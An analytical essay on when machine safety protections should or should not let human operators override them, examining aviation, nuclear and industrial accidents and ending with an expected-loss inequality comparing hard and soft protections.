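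The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group at first blamed the operators most. In 1992 it concluded that some of the bypasses had been within the rules and that the loss of emergency cooling had not contributed to the accident, and it gave much more weight to the reactor's design. One of the design flaws was in the emergency shutdown. When the control rods were inserted from almost fully withdrawn positions, their graphite sections displaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction. The final surge in power came just after the operators had pressed the shutdown button. A shutdown that nobody could block would not have reliably protected that reactor, because the shutdown itself was dangerous.

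Industrial machines give a better idea of how often people disable protections in ordinary work. In 2006, Germany's federation of statutory accident insurers for industry published a survey of metalworking firms. It estimated that workers had defeated about 37 per cent of the protective devices on machines, permanently or occasionally. The federation attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to this. These figures are estimates from people responsible for safety, not counts from inspections, but even at half the estimated rate, defeating protective devices would be common.

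The survey supports the claim that people will get rid of a protection that hinders them, but it also exposes a problem with removing the override. Many machine guards already have no override, since nobody can run the machine with the guard open while the interlock is working. Workers bypass the interlock instead, and as with the truck's brake assistant, this removes the protection for longer than an override would.

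Removing the override may therefore do little good unless the designer also removes the reason for wanting one. People often bypass guards because they have to set up the machine, clear a jam or watch the tool at work, and the guard makes this slow or impossible. Workers have less reason to tamper with a machine that has a special mode for these jobs, in which it moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a button. The same reasoning favours hard protections that seldom interfere with ordinary work, such as an airliner's 2.5 g limit, which few pilots have a routine reason to exceed.

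### When the operator intends harm

Warnings and training work only if the operator wants to avoid an accident. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, describes how he waited until the captain had left the cockpit and then changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest value an A320 accepts. The autopilot flew the descent. The co-pilot kept the door locked and did not respond to controllers, the cabin interphone or people hitting the door. An automatic ground-proximity warning to pull up sounded for the last 25 seconds of the flight.

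A pilot who means to crash an aircraft will use any available override, so this case meets the premise about overrides almost by definition. The passengers also have no say in the matter, which is a moral reason to overrule the pilot.

Medical screening is an alternative to removing the override, but it can miss dangerously ill pilots. Under aviation medical standards, a 1 per cent annual risk of a pilot becoming incapacitated is acceptable because a second pilot can take over. The BEA argued that this reasoning does not hold when a mental disorder leads a pilot to endanger the aircraft on purpose. It suggested a target at least a hundred times stricter, 0.01 per cent, for failing to detect such a disorder, and acknowledged that this might be hard to reach. Specialists told the investigators that the onset of sudden psychosis is impossible to predict, and that examinations can fail when a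 patient hides an illness. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis in the co-pilot and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the airline or the authorities.

A second pilot is not a dependable safeguard either. The BEA found 12 events since 1980, excluding terrorism, in which a crew member deliberately endangered a flight, or may have, or in which a mental disorder affected its safety. Seven were fatal, killing 425 people in total. On a Japan Airlines DC-8 in 1982, a Royal Air Maroc ATR 42 in 1994 and an EgyptAir Boeing 767 in 1999, another pilot was in the cockpit or returned to it but could not save the aircraft. In the EgyptAir case, investigators could not determine why the relief co-pilot acted as he did.

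Deciding which command a machine should have refused is harder. In the Germanwings crash, and in the 2013 loss of a LAM Mozambique aircraft that killed 33 people, someone set the autopilot to descend to an altitude below the terrain. A computer with a terrain map could have rejected those settings. But in the Japan Airlines, Royal Air Maroc and EgyptAir crashes, the autopilot was off and a pilot pushed the nose down by hand. The Japan Airlines captain did so 164 feet above the water on final approach, when an aircraft is supposed to be descending. A control that blocked only the altitude setting would still let a pilot crash the aircraft by hand. To block every method, it would have to take over the flying.

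Removing an override to guard against one threat can leave people exposed to another, as the cockpit door shows. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, regulators required doors that resist gunfire and forced entry and that either pilot can lock. On the A320, crew outside can enter an emergency code in case the pilots are unconscious, but a pilot inside can refuse them entry. On the Germanwings flight, nobody in the cabin, including the captain, could override the lock, which protected the co-pilot. Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016) reports that the BEA recommended no change to the doors, on the grounds that no system can stop threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. Taking authority away from one group gives it to another, in this case to whoever is alone at the controls.

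### An autopilot that nobody on board can switch off

In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an automatic system that, once activated, would fly an aircraft to a landing and accept no commands from anyone on board. A pilot could activate it with a switch, people on the ground could do so by radio, or a sensor could do so if it detected force against the cockpit door. The system would have its own power supply so that a hijacker could not disable it by pulling a circuit breaker. Boeing designed it to counter hijackers, but the Germanwings crash revived interest in the idea, and the head of Germany's air traffic control agency suggested developing a way for people on the ground to take command of an airliner in an emergency.

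The BEA's timeline allows an estimate of how much time each of the three triggers would have left on Flight 9525. The co-pilot would not have pressed the switch. A sensor set to react to violent blows on the door would have triggered at the earliest 96 seconds before impact, when those blows began. Controllers first called the aircraft without getting an answer more than seven minutes before impact, when it was at about 30,000 feet. They would have needed some of that time to rule out a radio failure before using the remote trigger, but only that trigger would have left a comfortable margin.

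Pilots object most to a link that lets the ground take over an airliner, because an attacker could use it too and the crew could not take back control. Designers could reduce this risk by letting the ground only activate the system, while the system on board chooses the destination and route. An attacker could then force a landing but not a crash. However, after a false activation, the crew would still be unable to intervene if the chosen airport lay under a thunderstorm.

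Pilots' representatives also argue that people on board know things that controllers do not, such as where smoke is coming from or how a damaged aircraft is handling. This objection is strongest if ordinary emergencies can trigger the system. It is weaker if the system activates only when the aircraft is descending towards terrain without explanation and the crew does not answer, because a crew dealing with smoke can usually say so, or at least turn away from the terrain.

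The independent power supply is harder to defend. Crews fight electrical fires partly by cutting power to the burning equipment. A power supply that prevents a hijacker from switching the system off also prevents the crew from doing so if the system catches fire.

The technology to land a plane automatically already exists. In 2020, US regulators approved Garmin's Autoland for small aircraft. After a passenger presses a button, it selects an airport, radios air traffic control and lands the plane. A pilot can switch it off, which is sensible because the system is meant for a pilot who has fainted and may recover, but this also means it would not stop a pilot who intends to crash.

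### The risk of the handover

Even a well-meaning and competent operator can cause an accident when taking control back from a machine. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, consider inadequate transfer of control between person and machine a major hazard of automation in nuclear plants. They cite Arkansas Nuclear One, where in 2010 operators did not properly complete the switch from automatic to manual control of the control rods. The reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, and the coolant pressure became too high.

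Mascherona and colleagues examined how each possible action by the person or the machine could become unsafe. A person may take over without knowing the current state of the plant, start to take over and not finish, or demand control during a phase that only the machine can manage safely. The machine may signal for help only after the critical phase has begun, or stop checking for trouble before the person is fully in control.

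This is a reason to remove the override even if people's judgement is no worse than the automatic control's. If the operator cannot take control during a fast protective action, the transfer of control cannot go wrong. But the size of the benefit is unknown, because the analysis lists hazards without estimating their probabilities. The paper calls the transfer phase "highly risky", but the study it cites for this is about catastrophic takeover by large language models, which is a different subject. The Arkansas incident is better evidence, although it is a single case.

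A non-overridable control also involves handovers, because it takes control from the person at the start and returns it at the end. The machine may take over too late, or fail to take over when the operator is incapacitated. Returning control is least risky when the protective action ends in a safe state, which usually gives operators time to find out what has happened.

Mascherona and colleagues conclude that automation in nuclear plants should support human judgement, not replace it, and they do not recommend removing the override. But they assumed from the start that any practical nuclear plant would keep a person in control or supervising, so they did not compare shared control with full automation. Their paper does support a narrower rule that once a fast protective action has begun, people should take over at a defined point or not at all.

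### Air India 171 and a lockout on the fuel switches

Air India Flight 171 is a hard test because its cause is still unknown and pilots sometimes need to cut off fuel, which a lockout would prevent. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the aircraft reached its maximum speed about three seconds after lift-off. Immediately afterwards, the two engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The switches returned to "run" about 10 and 14 seconds after the speed peaked, and the engine computers began relighting both engines automatically. The first engine had started to recover when the recording ended, 15 seconds after the second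 switch moved back.

The AAIB has not explained why the switches moved or said which pilot asked the question. Its final report was due on the first anniversary of the crash, but investigators were still analysing the engines then, according to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026). On 18 November 2026 the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stage, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026). At the beginning of December the report still had no publication date. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reports that an Indian pilots' federation wants investigators to first examine the electrical failure it says the jet suffered in 2022, though it does not assert that the failure contributed to the crash.

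The switches already have a simple soft protection, a lock that a pilot has to pull the switch out of before moving it. In 2018 the FAA warned that some Boeing 737s had switches with the lock disengaged, and the AAIB notes that the 787's switches are similar. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, which were voluntary. Maintenance records showed no reported defect in the crashed aircraft's switches since 2023.

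Zee News' *Air India plane's fuel control switches found to be okay* (2026) reports that in February 2026 checks on a different Air India 787, the switches stayed locked under full force in the proper direction but moved easily to "cutoff" when someone pushed them the wrong way. The manufacturer later examined the switch from that aircraft and found nothing abnormal, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026). Neither result establishes what happened on Flight 171.

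Whether a lockout would have helped depends on the cause, which is still unexplained. A stronger mechanical lock can stop a hand or a sleeve from moving the switch, but not a false electrical signal. A lockout in the engine's software might reject both an accidental switch movement and a false signal, if it sat between the switch and the fuel valve. Neither kind of lockout would fix a fault in the valve itself.

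Blocking a command in the phase of operation where it makes no sense has good precedents. In 1967, the supertanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall after somebody had put its steering selector in a position that disconnected the wheel from the rudder. Harel argues that the ship should have blocked this maintenance setting while under way. Modern jet airliners block reverse thrust in the air, and pilots have little reason to object because no in-flight emergency calls for it.

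Fuel cutoff is different because crews use it to deal with an engine fire or severe engine damage. They also use it when both engines fail, because Boeing's procedure for restarting them is to move the switches to "cutoff" and back to "run". A lockout lasting the whole climb could keep fuel flowing to a burning engine or prevent the crew from restarting both engines after they failed.

A lockout for only the first few hundred feet would do much less harm. Airlines commonly tell crews to concentrate on flying and not to shut down an engine, even one on fire, until the aircraft is at least 400 feet above the ground. A lockout up to that height would block a command that crews are not supposed to give anyway. It would protect against an accidental movement just after lift-off, but would delay a deliberate one by only a few seconds.

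A better design would depend on the state of the engines instead of the height. It would let the crew cut fuel to either engine, but in flight it would prevent them from shutting down the last engine with normal thrust and no fire warning. Twin-engine airliners can climb on one engine, so the crew could still deal with a fire. If both engines failed, the lock would release and the crew could still follow the restart procedure.

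This interlock would have drawbacks too. It could prevent pilots from shutting down a second engine that was shaking itself apart while its sensors still showed normal thrust. The fire handles in the cockpit also cut off fuel, so the designer would have to decide whether to lock them as well. Nobody is likely to pull a fire handle by brushing against it. Leaving the handles unlocked would let the crew bypass a faulty interlock, but it would also let a pilot bypass the interlock to cause harm.

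TransAsia Flight 235 provides stronger evidence for such an interlock. In February 2015, the twin-engine turboprop lost power in one engine shortly after take-off from Taipei. Taiwan's investigators found that the crew had then shut down the working engine. The crash killed 43 people. An interlock on the last working engine would have blocked that command, provided it detected that the first engine was no longer producing thrust. Whether it would also have saved Flight 171 depends on why the switches moved.

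## The argument for keeping the override

A rule built into a machine is a decision that somebody made in advance, without seeing the situation in which it would apply. The argument for keeping the override starts from this fact:

1. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which a control will act.
2. Sensors and software sometimes fail.
3. The person at the scene sometimes knows something that the machine does not measure.
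4. An override lets that person use this knowledge to prevent harm.

The conclusion is that the override should stay. The disagreement is about the fourth premise. Hardly anyone disputes the first three, and they are compatible with the argument for removing the override, since a machine can handle most stalls better than a pilot and still mistake a gust for a stall.

Some engineers turn the conclusion into a general principle. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) propose fourteen design rules. One of them, "Defer to People", requires that people be able to take full control of an automated system and that the system follow their directions. They argue that people are always responsible for the outcome, even while the automation is in control, so they must have the power to change it. This argument rests on responsibility,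 while the four premises concern preventing harm, so someone could accept it even if overrides caused slightly more accidents than they prevented.

Jalaeian and colleagues based their rules on 120 articles and revised them after 21 practitioners tried them on existing designs. That is a reasonable way to make rules usable, but it does not test whether machines that defer to people have fewer accidents. Jalaeian and colleagues also call for such evaluation.

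Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, likewise treat the human override as the last layer of control when automatic safeguards fail. However, some of the five experts they interviewed objected to the assumption that control is mainly exercised by the person over the robot. They said a robot sometimes has to temporarily take over from the person, especially when the person makes a mistake or time is short.

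### A gust that the software treated as a stall

On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board came in to land at Bilbao on a gusty night. Spain's accident investigator describes what happened in CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006). With the flaps fully extended, the aircraft's stall protection took over at an angle of attack of 12°. But the software did not wait for the wing to reach 12°. It used an anticipated angle:

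anticipated angle = measured angle + f × (rate of increase in degrees per second),

where f rose from 0 to 1 as the pilot moved the stick from 5° to 10° nose-up. With the stick well back, a wing at 9° whose angle was growing by 4° per second would count as being at 13°. Airbus had added this term so that the protection would act sooner if a pilot manoeuvred violently.

In the last few seconds of the approach, the aircraft flew through a downdraught and then a strong updraught. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks to flare (raise the nose to soften the touchdown). An A320 adds the two pilots' stick inputs together, and the combined input passed 10° just as the updraught was rapidly increasing the angle of attack. The protection activated, although the measured angle of attack never exceeded 10° and the protection would have allowed 15°. A gust from behind then reduced the airspeed. According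 to CIAIAC, the software may have responded as if this were the start of a slow oscillation and lowered the nose to damp it.

To release the protection, a pilot had to push the stick forward, which no pilot is likely to do just above a runway while sinking at 1,200 feet per minute. The captain called for full power below 50 feet, too late for the engines to respond. The aircraft hit the runway at 4.75 g and its nose gear collapsed. Twenty-five people were injured, apparently all in the evacuation, and the aircraft was too expensive to repair.

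No sensor had failed. When Airbus simulated the flight, its simulation matched the real aircraft's behaviour, so the control had worked as designed in a situation its designers had not considered. Bilbao is also good evidence for the fourth premise. The pilots could see the runway, they wanted to do something ordinary, and the wing's angle of attack was at least 5° below the limit. If pulling harder had overridden the protection, they could probably have landed less violently. An override was not the only remedy, though. CIAIAC noted that the accident might not have happened if the crew had used less flap, if only one pilot had pulled, or if they had decided earlier to abandon the landing.

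Airbus kept the hard protection but corrected its rule, removing the anticipation term and making the protection easier to release below 200 feet. FlightGlobal reported that this was the second time Airbus had modified the protection. Correcting the rule avoids giving pilots an override they might misuse in a real stall, but the correction usually comes after an accident. In September 1999, the same protection had kept an A320 from flaring gently in Canada, and the aircraft touched down short and struck construction barriers.

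Young and colleagues attribute such failures to the machine's lack of information about context and the pilot's intentions. The example they cite, an A320 that crashed into trees during a 1988 air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, is doubtful. French investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had flown very low and slowly with the engines idling and added power too late. Bilbao fits their description much better, because the position of a stick does not show whether the pilot is trying to flare or to pull out of a dive.

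### A false reading that lasted two seconds

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the fault to one of the aircraft's three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack and other values. The unit started sending brief false values, or spikes, many of them apparently because it had labelled the value of one measurement as another. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received contradictory stall and overspeed warnings.

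The flight computers compared the three angles of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted whatever readings came next. This method handled single spikes well and filtered out almost all the spikes on that flight. But two minutes after the fault began, one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another, of 50.6°, was present when it ended. The computers averaged this with the correct reading from the second unit and got 26°, far beyond a stall, so they pushed the nose down. A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have turned off the stall protection if the average had been above 30°.

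The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in all. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

Airbus's engineers had identified the risk that a false angle of attack could push the nose down, but not the pattern of spikes that would get through the filter. According to the ATSB, engineers usually start from the known ways a component can fail, and neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen repeated spikes before. Tests did not find the flaw either, because nobody would have thought to test two spikes 1.2 seconds apart without already suspecting a problem. Airbus had introduced the flaw in the early 1990s, when it redesigned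 the filter to correct a different problem found in flight tests.

The control's flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down once in 28 million flight hours, which is within the range that certification guidance allows for an effect this severe. But nobody knows how many stalls the control prevented in the same period, so that rate alone can't show whether it did more good than harm.

An override would have been of limited help to the captain, because the false command lasted under two seconds and even a quick pilot needs part of that time to react. An override could have made the dive shallower, but many of the unbelted passengers would probably still have hit the ceiling. The ATSB points out that a startled pilot could also have pulled too hard and thrown people about even more violently.

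A bypass would have prevented the dive. The crew had two minutes to switch off the part of the faulty unit that measured angle of attack, but they received no message to do so and had no reason to suspect that the fault could affect the flight controls. In December 2008, the same kind of fault occurred on another Qantas A330, whose crew had a new procedure from Airbus. They switched off the air data from the faulty unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive.

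Crews have also recovered from a false intervention after it began. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in place during the climb out of Bilbao, and the stall protection put the aircraft into a descent in which it lost about 4,000 feet. The crew stopped the descent, consulted the airline's technicians, and then switched off part of the air data system, which disabled the protection. This supports the fourth premise, but the crew had altitude to spare and enough time to ask for help.

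### The 737 MAX crashes

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are perhaps the most familiar argument for the override. Jalaeian and colleagues use them to illustrate their principle. They write that the automation kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to retake control, but they don't mention that the pilots had two ways of stopping it.

The system responsible was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It acted only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, and relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Each time it activated, it could tilt the stabiliser by up to 2.5° in a little over nine seconds.

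Pilots could interrupt a burst with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high, MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. They could also disconnect the trim motor with two cut-out switches between the seats, but then had to turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. Pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS on the MAX.

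The fault first appeared on a flight that landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a replacement sensor on a Lion Air MAX was reading about 21° too high, according to the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to lower the nose. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming with the hand wheel. Their written report did not mention the stall warning or their use of the switches, and the mechanics did not find the faulty sensor.

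The next morning, the aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel the bursts of nose-down trim. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA then told airlines that a false sensor reading could trigger repeated nose-down trim, and that crews should respond with the existing procedure for runaway trim, which includes using the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed soon after take-off and showed an angle of about 75°, while the right showed about 15°. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew used the cut-out switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted.

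Switching off the electric trim motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted nose-down. The engines were still near take-off thrust, and the crew could not turn the hand wheel, most likely because the force of the air on the tail was too great at that speed. About two and a half minutes later, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so somebody had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft went into a dive that killed all 157 people on board.

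These crashes are the strongest objection to the fourth premise. An override prevents harm only if somebody recognises the fault in time, knows which control stops it, and can still operate the machine afterwards. The crew of Flight 610 did not use the right switches. The crew of Flight 302 used them fairly quickly, but could not recover from the position in which MCAS had left the aircraft. Using the switches saved one of the three flights with this fault. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a faulty control can still cause harm when people are able to override it.

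Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other alerts that a failed sensor sets off. On both fatal flights, the captain's column was shaking to warn of a stall and the two pilots' speed and height readings disagreed, so the moving trim wheel was only one of several signs that something was wrong.

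### Can better overrides solve the problem?

Defenders of the override reply that it failed on the MAX because it was a bad one, and that engineers can repair it. Shneiderman argues that Boeing's designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual control. The hand wheel was also flawed, because it became hardest to turn when the crew needed it most.

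The changes that the FAA required in 2020 before the MAX could fly again dealt with much of this. Pilots now learn about MCAS and practise its failures in a simulator. MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot compensate by pulling on the column. This limit makes overriding MCAS depend far less on diagnosing the fault, because a pilot will pull back when the aircraft's nose drops without having to know why.

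The reply is therefore convincing for the MAX, but it doesn't support the premise in every case. Training works for faults that somebody has already identified. The second Qantas crew needed only 28 seconds because the first accident had led to a procedure, whereas the first crew had two minutes but no way of knowing what to do. No training would let a pilot reliably cancel a command that lasts less than two seconds. Much of the improvement to the MAX also came from changes to the aircraft, so the override alone doesn't explain its safer record since 2020.

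A better test of an override is whether it works when people do what comes naturally. At Bilbao, the pilots pulled back, but they needed to push to release the automatic control. On the MAX, pulling the column did not stop the trim. In 1994, a China Airlines A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, after the first officer accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots pushed the column forward to land, but this did not disconnect the autopilot, which was tilting the stabiliser the other way to climb. The aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled. Young and colleagues describe this mode as hard protection, but the crew could disconnect the autopilot with a button. They did so after about half a minute, when the stabiliser was already near its nose-up limit.

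However, overrides that respond to instinct can also be misused. A pilot who panics in a real stall may pull back hard, and the machine cannot distinguish this pull from the justified one at Bilbao. An override that needs no diagnosis is easier to use when the machine is wrong, but also when the person is wrong. The Boeing 747 crew who pulled out of a dive over the Pacific in 1985 needed to exceed the aircraft's limits, but other crews with the same freedom might break an airframe that was in no danger.

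### One fault in a whole fleet

A mistake in a control's design is present in every copy, whereas a pilot's mistake usually affects one aircraft. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down with its autopilot on. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*, which credits French investigators, reports that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, describes the loss of altitude as brief and limited and the rest of the flight as uneventful. That understates the incident, because the aircraft diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital, according to Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*.

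The suspected cause was a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. The ATSB had considered a similar explanation for the fault on Qantas 72, a high-energy particle striking a chip, but had too little evidence to decide. It warned in 2011 that such strikes were a continuing hazard for aircraft electronics and that regulators had no specific requirements for handling them.

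On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. It allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. In the worst case, EASA said, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Once the structure had failed, a pilot's override would be useless. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* counts more than 6,000 affected aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) lists 2,007 aircraft covered by the order in the United States, of which about 550 might need the work. The remedy was to return to the previous version of the computer, so an update had evidently spread the weakness through the fleet.

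Shared faults matter even if they cause no more failures on average. Suppose that each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, as drivers' mistakes mostly are, there will be one a day on average, and a day with ten or more will come about once in 24,000 years. Now suppose that all the cars have the same fault, which strikes them together on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 happen at once, which is more than any emergency service could cope with.

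An override can limit the harm when the same fault affects many cars at once. If a fault affected 10,000 cars and drivers could overrule it nine times out of ten, 1,000 cars would fail instead of 10,000. Drivers differ from the machine and from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. Engineers combine sensors of different designs for the same reason.

People make shared mistakes too, as the operators at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse did after similar training. A fault shared by every machine causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in all of them at once. The flaw behind the Qantas dive existed in A330s and A340s from 1992, but the sensor failure that triggered it was so rare that the flaw is known to have caused only one accident. Solar radiation is more worrying because a single storm can reach many aircraft in the same few hours. Ice and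 heat can also affect many aircraft at once within a region. EASA (2012) reported that all the angle-of-attack sensors on an A330 had become blocked during a climb, which set off the stall protection. It suspected a type of plate fitted around the sensors, and many A320-family aircraft had the same part.

Engineers can also remove a shared fault everywhere with the same repair, which is not possible with pilots' mistakes. The FAA estimated that the work on each affected A320 would take three hours.

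### Attacks on controls that nobody can overrule

An attacker can trigger the same failure in many machines at once, which seldom happens by accident. Somebody who finds a weakness in one car's software may be able to exploit it in every car of that model, at a time of their choosing. If the safety system has no override, the people at the scene cannot take back control.

Safety controls have already been targets. In 2017, attackers broke into the controllers that were meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia if it became dangerous. They tried to install their own program, but something went wrong and the controllers stopped the plant, which exposed the attack. Had they succeeded, they could have deliberately caused a missed hazard by preventing a necessary shutdown. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position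 that allowed reprogramming.

An attacker who can fool a machine's sensors does not have to break into the machine. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a Tesla stop by showing a stop sign for a fraction of a second on a roadside screen. A driver can override such a stop by pressing the accelerator. Passengers in a car without pedals would have to wait for the software or remote staff to move it, and if an attacker stopped hundreds of cars at once, the staff could not attend to them all.

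The risk depends heavily on how the control is built. A sealed mechanical limiter with no data connection is a poor target, even though no driver can overrule it, because an attacker would have to tamper with one truck at a time. A networked control that accepts software updates is a much better target. An override can also help an attacker, since a hijacker in the cockpit can use it too. Where cutting the power leaves the system in a safe state, designers can fit a stop switch that cuts it directly and that no software can disable. This limits what a remote attacker could do without giving people at the scene full control.

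## Calculating when an override does more harm than good

Removing an override stops people from rejecting the machine's interventions, both correct and wrong. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how often the machine is wrong, how well people recognise its mistakes, and how harmful a wrong intervention is compared with rejecting a correct one. Inagaki and Sheridan calculated how likely a warning, soft protection and hard protection each were to prevent the accident in a lane-change example.

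### The lane-change model

The car's computer has to make two correct judgements: that the driver is about to change lanes, and that a faster car makes this unsafe. Write P("action" | action) for the chance that the computer detects a lane change the driver really is about to make, and P("unsafe" | unsafe) for the chance that it recognises an unsafe situation. The quotation marks denote what the computer judges, as opposed to what is true. Hard protection prevents the accident with probability

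P("action" | action) × P("unsafe" | unsafe).

Soft protection works only if the driver also gives way to the stiff wheel, so its chance of working is this product times the chance that the driver gives way. For a warning, the product is instead multiplied by the chance that the driver heeds it. Suppose the two judgements are right 95 and 98 per cent of the time, and drivers give way to the stiff wheel 80 per cent of the time and heed 60 per cent of warnings. Hard protection then prevents 93 per cent of the accidents, soft protection 74 per cent and a warning 56 per cent.

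Hard protection had to come first in this comparison, because multiplying by a probability cannot make a number larger. The comparison leaves out what happens when the computer is wrong. The computer intervenes wrongly if it correctly detects a lane change but mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one. The probability of this is P("action" | action) × P("unsafe" | safe). It is the same for all three designs, but the error does the least harm under a warning, which only annoys the driver.

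The error rates are equal only if all three designs act at the same moment. A warning has to come early enough for the driver to react, and at that point the computer has less information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting longer would reduce false alarms but leave the driver less time to respond. A protection that acts by itself can act later, so in practice it could be wrong less often than a warning.

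They also modelled a car that brakes when the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver has not reacted. If the driver is in fact already braking, the automatic braking may only feel a little stronger than expected. If the road ahead is clear, braking could cause a rear-end collision. Both are errors by the computer, but counting them equally would be misleading.

### An inequality for the override

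Inagaki and Sheridan describe the costs of errors in words but do not put numbers on them. The extension that follows is original here and not part of their paper. It compares a hard protection with a soft one that acts on the same readings. Given that the machine has intervened, let

- q be the chance that the intervention is right
- w be the chance that people override a right intervention
- c be the chance that they override a wrong one
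- A be the average loss if a dangerous command takes effect
- B be the average loss if the machine blocks a safe or necessary command.

Under hard protection, the only losses after an intervention come from wrong ones, so the expected loss is (1 − q)·B. Under soft protection, people sometimes push through a right intervention, which costs q·w·A on average. They also sometimes give way to a wrong one, which costs (1 − q)·(1 − c)·B. Removing the override is therefore better when

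(1 − q)·B < q·w·A + (1 − q)·(1 − c)·B,

which simplifies to

q·w·A > (1 − q)·c·B.

The left side is the harm people do by overriding the machine when it is correct, and the right side is the harm they prevent by overriding it when it is wrong. Neither side includes hazards the machine misses, because it takes no action in those cases that people could override.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) earlier proposed an expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The rule uses how often failures occur, how often the person and the machine each miss them or raise false alarms, and how serious those errors are. The inequality above applies the same kind of reasoning to a person who reacts to a machine.

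If people never override a right intervention (w = 0), the left side is zero and there is no case for removing the override. If they override right and wrong interventions equally often (w = c), w and c cancel, leaving q·A > (1 − q)·B, which is also the condition for the intervention itself to do more good than harm. So when people cannot tell right interventions from wrong ones, removing the override improves any protection that does more good than harm.

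### How the frequency of hazards changes the answer

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous. The machine blocks 99 per cent of dangerous commands and 0.1 per cent of safe ones. People override 30 per cent of right interventions and 90 per cent of wrong ones, so w = 0.3 and c = 0.9. Let A, the loss when one dangerous command takes effect, equal 1.

Out of a million commands, 1,000 are dangerous and the machine blocks 990 of them. It also blocks 999 of the 999,000 safe ones. The share of blocked commands that are dangerous, q, is therefore 990/1,989, or about 0.498. The machine classifies 99.9 per cent of all commands correctly, yet slightly more than half of those it blocks are safe.

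If wrongly blocking a command does a tenth as much harm as letting a dangerous one take effect (B = 0.1), the left side of the inequality is 0.149 and the right side is 0.045, so removing the override is better. At B = 0.5, the right side rises to 0.226, so keeping the override is better. The two designs are equally good at B = 0.33.

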